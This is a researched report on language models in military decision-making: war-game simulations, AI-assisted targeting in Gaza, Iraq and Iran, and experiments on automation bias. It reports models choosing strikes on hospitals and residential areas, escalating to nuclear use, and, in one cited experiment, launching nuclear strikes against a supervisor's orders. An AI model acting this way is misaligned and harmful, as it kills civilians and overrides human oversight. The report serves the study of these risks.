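In each simulation, one model controls six fictional nations for 14 days. Oceana starts the war with a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour Eastland that causes more than 400 casualties in a day. Paxon, a distant power with ties to Eastland, has put its forces on alert but has not joined the war. Novara and Glacis have increased their patrols, and Nemoris is a neutral mediator.

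Every day, the model reads a description of the six countries and a history of the war so far. It then picks up to three actions for each country from a fixed list of 30, and can send any number of messages. A language model, prompted separately, briefly summarizes the consequences before the next day begins.

Half the actions in the catalogue do not involve force, such as peace talks, ceasefires, patrols and sanctions. The other 15 are strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Striking a dual-use target is lawful in some circumstances. The civilian targets include a hospital, a religious gathering and a residential district. Drinkall describes the effects plainly. The hospital strike, for example, means "ending emergency care for the area", so a model that chose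 it was not misled by the label.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. For each model, ten were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but did not mention the law of war. No person reviewed the models' choices.

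### The four measures, worked by hand

Drinkall scores each model in four ways:

- The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation.
- The dual-use target rate is the same average for dual-use targets.
- The mean simulated casualty value is the average number of deaths assigned to each civilian or dual-use strike.
- The maximum simulated casualty value takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages those figures.

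Drinkall assigned each type of target a death toll by averaging the three deadliest clear cases in a database of real attacks from the past decade. A bridge gets 5 deaths and a hospital 210. The values are high by design, and a single case can dominate them. Most of the hospital figure comes from one attack that killed 471 people, while the other two killed 100 and 60.

Suppose a model produces these two invented simulations:

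| Simulation | Strikes, with assigned deaths | Civilian strikes | Dual-use strikes | Total deaths | Deadliest strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge 5, power station 10, railway station 30 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | Bridge 5, port 19, hospital 210 | 1 | 2 | 234 | 210 |

The scores are then:

- civilian target rate = (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5
- dual-use target rate = (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5
- mean casualty value = (45 + 234) ÷ 6 = 46.5
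- maximum casualty value = (30 + 210) ÷ 2 = 120

Without the hospital, the mean would be 69 ÷ 5, or 13.8. A few strikes on civilian sites can sharply raise a model's mean, even if its other choices stay the same. Strikes on military targets are assigned no deaths, although bombing a weapons factory could kill many civilians.

### What the models struck

All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations.

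| | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

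The models mostly avoided civilian targets. Six nations taking three actions a day for 14 days can take 252 actions per simulation. Five of the 29 options other than messages are civilian strikes, so nations that used every action and chose among these options at random would order about 43 civilian strikes. LLaMA ordered three or four per simulation, which shows a strong tendency to avoid such strikes, though the law forbids all of them.

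The civilian strikes were concentrated in certain simulations. Gemini's average implies 27 civilian strikes, all in five of its 30 simulations. LLaMA's implies 104, in 20 simulations. For both models, simulations with any civilian strikes averaged about five, so the models differed mainly in how often a simulation included any.

LLaMA was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to attack a civilian target at least once. With 30 simulations each, GPT-4o and Gemini showed no clear difference from each other, and the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. The region made no clear difference to civilian strikes.

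The models' choices became more harmful as the wars went on. Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four days to 27.7 in the last five. A four-day test of Gemini would have shown no civilian strikes, so testers should run a planning tool for as long as staff would use it.

Drinkall's design cannot show why the models became more aggressive as the days passed. Each day's prompt contains a longer record of violence, which may lead a model to continue in the same way. The prompt also gives the day's number out of 14, so the models may have been reacting to the approaching end. Researchers could separate these explanations by hiding the number of days left.

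The results also don't show whether the models attacked countries outside the war. Drinkall counts strikes by type of target, not by country, so an attack on an airbase in neutral Nemoris would count as an ordinary military strike.

### Earlier war games

Drinkall adapted the code from an earlier experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which used eight invented nations and allowed them to use nuclear weapons. All the models tested escalated at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models produced rare cases of extreme violence or nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) adds that the escalation was sudden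 and followed no reliable pattern.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move US-China war game with no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on which model the researchers used and on whether they had it act out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The models also failed to reproduce the influence of the players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

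These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the escalation rates they measured are weak evidence about later models. The experiments' lasting contribution is their method, particularly the comparison with human experts.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

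Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The 95 percent figure appears to count every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two options that are threats or warnings rather than attacks. To represent accidents, the simulation also sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, which happened in 86 percent of games. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 95 percent.

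All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the scale. Claude never reached it, but it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, compared with 79 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate. Even so, a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 the most restrained of the three models.

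The models also differed in what they proposed to hit. In its reasoning for one nuclear campaign, GPT-5.2 limited the strikes to military targets and ruled out population centres. Gemini threatened a full launch against the other side's population centres. Such a launch would plainly violate the legal principle of distinction.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The rules of the game probably explain part of this. The side that chose the more extreme option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while the other did not would therefore lose territory.

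Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, he mentioned the nuclear taboo but concluded that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered".

Payne answers that the briefings cannot have determined the outcome, because all three models had the same briefings and behaved very differently. This is a good reply about the differences between the models, but it is less convincing about why all three crossed the nuclear threshold in most of their games. The experiment is better evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when the rules reward escalation than that they would advise a real government to use them.

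### One question at a time

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues published a test that included GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. The models answered separate questions and had no opponent, so the test does not replicate Payne's game. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was making the decision, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

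In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers in which a model chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

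That figure is a share of answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, so the two aren't directly comparable. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two sides about 31 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.981³¹, or about 45 percent. Payne's scoring, deadlines and hostile opponents may explain much of the gap between 45 and 95 percent.

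The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. An officer who asked once and got a moderate recommendation might have been advised to make a nuclear threat on the next try.

The advice also varied by country, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues note that different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate, and their test cannot show whether it was.

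### Tests of legal compliance

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios adapted from real conflicts since 1945. Many involved a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military objective next to a protected building. Experts in military law marked the legal constraints in each scenario, and the researchers measured how often each model's recommendations complied with them.

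Compliance with the rules ranged from 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on equipment in the field, to 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which still broke them about once in every twelve opportunities. Li and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when they compressed the models to fit on limited hardware. A military that tests a large model in a data centre and then sends a compressed version to the front would need to test the compressed version too.

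They also compared answers with and without explicit reasoning, in which a model sets out its steps before making a recommendation. They call this reasoning a highly effective safeguard against inadvertent violations. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that in a 2025 experiment on 12 models, stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Payne's models also reasoned at length before every move and still crossed the nuclear threshold. Reasoning may help a model identify a legal rule in a scenario built around one without making it more cautious in a contest it is losing.

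A more direct test would be to repeat Drinkall's simulations with a short statement of the law added to the prompt. If civilian strikes almost disappeared, the harmful default would be easy to correct, at least in a game. If they continued, designers would need limits outside the model. Drinkall did not make this comparison, and Payne left for future work whether different prompts would change the models' behaviour.

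Drinkall discusses work by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful orders and measured how often the models refused. Refusals are reassuring, but Drinkall doubts that they are enough, because a model can refuse an obviously criminal order and still make harmful choices that nobody asked for.

### The validity of model war games

Critics can object that these experiments offer the model the unlawful act as an option. Drinkall concedes that a catalogue half full of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and a tool that wrote its own plans might never suggest bombing a hospital. Jensen and colleagues defend fixed options because real planners also give leaders several courses of action to compare, and because fixed options let researchers change one thing at a time. This justifies using the results to compare models or prompts, but not to estimate how often a tool would propose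 an unlawful strike unprompted.

The models may also respond to these prompts as they would to a game or a story. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified threatening the enemy's cities partly by citing "the instruction" that the opportunity might not come again, which suggests it treated a dramatic line in the scenario as guidance on how to play. Drinkall asked the models to treat the consequences as real, but they may still have responded as if to a game or a story.

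But military staffs also use war games to choose real plans. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project meant to draft operations plans and run automated war games on proposed courses of action. Even if a model recommends reckless actions only when a prompt resembles a game, its answers could still affect which plan a commander sees.

The differences between models are the most useful result for a military buyer, but a model's brand does not predict how it will behave. Gemini 2.5 attacked the fewest civilian targets in Drinkall's test. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war in Payne's. In Jensen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58 percent of answers, but also chose nuclear use most often. These are different versions doing different tasks, so a good result in one test is little guide to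 the results in another. Buyers would need to test the exact version they intend to use on the work they intend to give it.

The results also cannot provide an error rate for tools already in use, because a fielded system adds its own data, instructions, filters and staff. A check against a no-strike list, for example, should stop an attack on a building listed as a hospital. Many targeting tools are not language models, and the results don't apply to software that looks for vehicles in aerial images. The gap between commercial and military models has narrowed, however. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for tasks such as drafting courses of action, and notes that Claude and GPT-4o had also become available on classified networks by early 2025.

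Drinkall's game also gives every target in its catalogue a correct label, whereas the target files that real tools use can be wrong. The simulations test how a model chooses among known targets, so they could overstate some dangers of a fielded tool and miss others.

Comparisons with people are scarce. Drinkall has no human baseline, and Payne compares the models with the historical record, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Leaders in real crises faced real consequences, while the models were playing a game, so that comparison can't isolate the difference between people and machines. Drinkall cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted war games encourage human players to escalate too, because the games hide the human toll.

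Lamparth and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving experts and models the same game. A similar test for targeting could have military officers play Drinkall's 14-day simulation with the same catalogue and briefings. They might attack far fewer civilian sites than LLaMA did, but that is not a safe assumption, since human planners put Chinese cities into SIOP-62.

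## Field evidence: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iraq and Iran

Militaries have used AI targeting tools in Gaza since at least 2021, in Iraq in 2024 and in Iran in 2026. Unlike the models in the simulations, these tools worked from files that could be wrong, and officers decided whether to act on the results. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, company demonstrations and journalists' reconstructions, because these armed forces have released few records of individual strikes.

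### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used an AI tool called Gospel to propose buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said a system widely believed to be Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where analysts had once found 50 in a year. Another tool, Lavender, rates people by their apparent links to Hamas and other armed groups.

The best-known claims about Lavender come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024. They said Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct, and the army then allowed wide use of the list.

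If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to an armed group. The true number could be higher. One source said developers had trained the software partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider fighters. A check that used the same broad definition would have counted such people as correctly identified.

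Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". Israeli officers told +972 that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and more than 100 to kill a senior commander, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the figure of 15 for high-level operatives. Under limits like these, even if an AI tool had identified every militant correctly, strikes based on its output could each have killed 15 or 20 bystanders.

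In its reply, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed proportionality for every strike.

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that people approved the targets, but they disagree about what its output meant and how carefully people checked it. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that officers had time to do one, and six anonymous accounts aren't enough to establish how the whole army behaved. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in strikes that used such tools.

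### What a Maven user sees

More is publicly known about the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which opens to a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", with white dots that give details such as an object's coordinates and whether it is friendly or hostile. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS.

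A user can switch from the map to live drone or satellite video, where computer vision software draws a yellow box around anything it classes as a possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. According to The Slop News, a minor website, three clicks turn a data point into a formal detection, which then moves across columns on the screen from detection to execution.

An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other forces that could attack a chosen target. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Maven also displays information about civilians in the area, but CSIS does not list civilian harm among the criteria for comparing strike options. If the ranking leaves it out, the user has to notice the danger to civilians and reject a higher-ranked option to avoid it.

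Language models are in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. One of its tools, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build new functions without writing code. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, an analyst asked an assistant in ordinary language about the battlefield and received proposed courses of action. A former Maven technology chief later told Manson that language models could help staff develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections.

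Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes a more direct role for AI. He writes that commanders can use it to list radars, missile batteries or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance and get new lists after a strike. Public accounts do not explain how the software calculates importance, and we would need to know this to judge what it tends to leave out.

Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. OpenAI replaced Anthropic after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).

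The case for Maven is mostly about speed. CSIS cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. It may be right, but the assessment it cites gives no error rate.

### How accurate Maven was

In an early test, Maven reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The test report does not appear to be public, and secondhand accounts differ about what the figures measure. The Slop News, which credits Forbes, presents them as overall accuracy and does not mention tanks.

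The accuracy figures also combine missed targets with false identifications. If Maven overlooked 40 of every 100 tanks, the army would lose targets, but if 40 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tractors, farmers could die.

Maven's accuracy also depends on conditions. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. These results come from older versions. CSIS says performance has improved dramatically since the exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

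### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack in Jordan killed three Americans. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she told Bloomberg. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes, and al-Rawi's brother received a letter of condolence dated January 2025.

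Airwars and The Independent identified al-Rawi as that casualty and asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The second answer weakens the first, because investigators who did not look for AI would find no indication of it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

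Even proof that Maven found the car would not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death. If a militia was using the car, the software may have identified it correctly, and the mistake may have been failing to see al-Rawi or accepting too much risk to people nearby. Airwars says his death appears to be the first from an AI-assisted strike that the US military has officially accepted, but the military has not accepted that AI assisted the strike.

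### Counting targets in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds on average. CSIS says that Maven helped with these strikes and that the total was ten times what was possible before it. Software can't be the only reason for the increase, since the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range.

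On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Klare reports that the White House called all of them legitimate military targets, although The New York Times and other outlets had reported the destruction of civilian facilities. The total included 1,450 "industrial base" targets, a category lawyers would need to examine closely because not every factory is a military objective.

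In June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn statement that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours (quoted in Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). He submitted the statement in a lawsuit by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, against Elon Musk's company xAI over pollution from gas turbines at one of its data centres.

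Stanley called this a sign of the efficiency that Grok Gov, a government version of xAI's language model, had made possible. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Justice Department credited Grok itself with enabling the strikes. Stanley and the department were both arguing that shutting down the turbines would harm national security, so they had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. The Washington Post had reported in March that the Pentagon used Claude and Maven to plan the attacks.

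Stanley's statement is good evidence that Maven supported strikes on a large scale, but weaker evidence about what any language model did. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used* points out that he named none of the 2,000 targets. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

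### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The two-storey school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The fullest account of the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and reports that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

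The attack also hit the compound. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart, but N.R. Jenzen-Jones, a munitions consultant, judged from images and video that the strikes were simultaneous or nearly so. A 40-minute gap would matter legally, because attackers who learn that they are hitting a school must call off the rest of the attack.

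Most counts of the dead come from Iranian officials:

- Iran's ambassador in Geneva said in the first days that 150 students had died, a figure that Reuters could not confirm, according to Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave a total of at least 175, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).
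- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
- The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.
- Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead in September, including at least 123 children.

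The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and its parts add up to its total of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. It is also close to Bloomberg's count. The figure of 168 is less reliable, because some reports give it as the number of children and others as the total. In March the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any of the figures.

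### Old data and bypassed warnings

The school had once been inside the military compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it a school.

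The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still described the building as part of the base. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

There may have been a later chance to catch the error. In a July report carried by the local broadcaster KEYT, CNN said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. The allegation comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published the warnings or named the people who saw them.

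According to Bloomberg, the site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when someone fed it into Maven along with other potential targets. It emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such a list, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut heavily, reviewed the site.

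### Whether AI contributed to the error

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or mistook it for a military building. The mistaken label came from old intelligence that people had failed to correct. Klare writes that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list", but according to Bloomberg's more detailed account, the site was already mislabelled when it entered Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets.

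People may have relied on Maven to catch the error. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. If they did rely on it, they treated the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound. This would resemble automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

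Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. But after the strike it added a feature that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and the feature has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Maven could therefore have had such a check earlier. Whether Palantir or the Pentagon should have asked for one depends on contracts and instructions that are not public.

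The CNN and Bloomberg reports seem to conflict, since one describes warnings that commanders ignored and the other describes staff waiting for warnings that never came. Both could be correct if the warnings appeared in a different system from Maven, or reached commanders but not the staff preparing the targets. The investigation report could settle this.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that AI software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have found the school. That is plausible, and Palantir's new feature supports it. But the strike also shows that buying AI software does not mean anyone has set it to look for schools.

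### The investigation so far

By early March, a preliminary American review had concluded that the United States was probably responsible. Hegseth then announced a full investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. On 14 July, President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what ..." As of September, the government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

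On 17 September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in another strike the same day. It found that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the finding is not binding but could support later legal cases.

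Officials say the Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months. In mid-October advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, and it had apparently not released the report by late November. On 22 November Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reported that Iran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and took the story from Iran's state broadcaster, so the claim needs confirmation from the courts.

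### Attributing harm to AI

The table separates the parts of each case that have solid support from the allegations, and lists the missing records.

| Case | Documented | Alleged | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender in Gaza | The army uses it and says analysts must check targets | 10 percent error rate; 20-second approvals; 15 or more accepted deaths per junior militant | Names it flagged, checks performed and resulting strikes |
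| Al-Rawi in Iraq | An American strike killed him; an official said AI helped find targets that night | AI helped select the car | What first identified the car, and the estimate of danger to bystanders |
| 2,000 targets in Iran | A Pentagon official swore that Maven workflows enabled the strikes | Grok made them possible | The model used and its output for each target |
| Minab | Missiles destroyed a working school whose conversion was visible in satellite images | Commanders bypassed warnings; staff expected Maven to catch old data | Alerts, screens and approvals for the site |

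AI can also contribute to civilian deaths even when it works correctly. Suppose one target file in 500 is dangerously out of date. A staff that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one such target every five days on average, while a staff that strikes 1,000 a day will hit two every day. By speeding up targeting, the software gives people less time to find the outdated files, even though the files are no worse than before. An investigator who looked only for software malfunctions would miss this problem.

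No one can calculate Maven's error rate from the Minab strike. One school among more than 1,000 targets on the first day would mean an error rate below 0.1 percent only if every other target was correct. To estimate the rate, an independent team would have to check a random sample of the strikes, including those nobody complained about.

Some of the necessary records may already exist, because this kind of software usually logs what users open and approve. In 2025, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had a standard label for AI-generated intelligence. If that label stayed in a target's file until the strike, Central Command could at least tell a family like al-Rawi's whether AI had been involved.

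## Experiments on people: whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

A software log can record that an officer opened a target file and approved it, but not whether the officer would have noticed a mistake in it. Researchers can test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. Such tests matter because armed forces often respond to worries about AI targeting by promising that a person approves every strike. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough.

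People can follow a machine when it is wrong, which is automation bias, or reject its advice when it is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Both errors have contributed to deaths. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles killed three people, partly because the automated system misidentified aircraft and its operators relied by habit on the automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the ship's correct identification of the plane, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

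### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 ordinary adults in nine countries whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). Participants had to compare the wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to answer.

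In most rounds, after participants answered, they saw a recommendation supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

How often people switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The rate was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people easier to sway, although those with the most background may have differed from the others in ways the study did not measure.

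Switching wasn't always a mistake, since some people changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, and only in the easier AI rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

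| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, reported share of rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same error, modelled for rounds with wrong advice only (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) |
| Did not switch although the advice was right, reported share of rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets made the dangerous error less than half as often as the civilians. But wrong advice still changed a cadet's answer about one time in twelve, although the evidence was on the screen.

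Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In their model, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who made the error. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians and came from a single institution, so something other than training could explain the gap.

### Good advice that people ignored

The 44 percent figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed, so it probably isn't the share of correct advice that cadets ignored. Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their total of 516 cadet rounds is too high for that. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, so the expected number of easy rounds with any AI advice is 236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524.

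A rough correction is possible. The advice would have been correct in about half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and cadets kept their answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, 199 of the 258 needed no change. The other 59 were wrong, and cadets kept about 30 of them despite the correct advice. In the other half of the rounds, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 199 times, and cadets switched to the wrong answer 20 times.

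By these estimates, cadets rejected about half of the good corrections and accepted a tenth of the bad ones. They may have been stubborn rather than suspicious of machines, since they switched about as rarely for a human analyst as for an algorithm.

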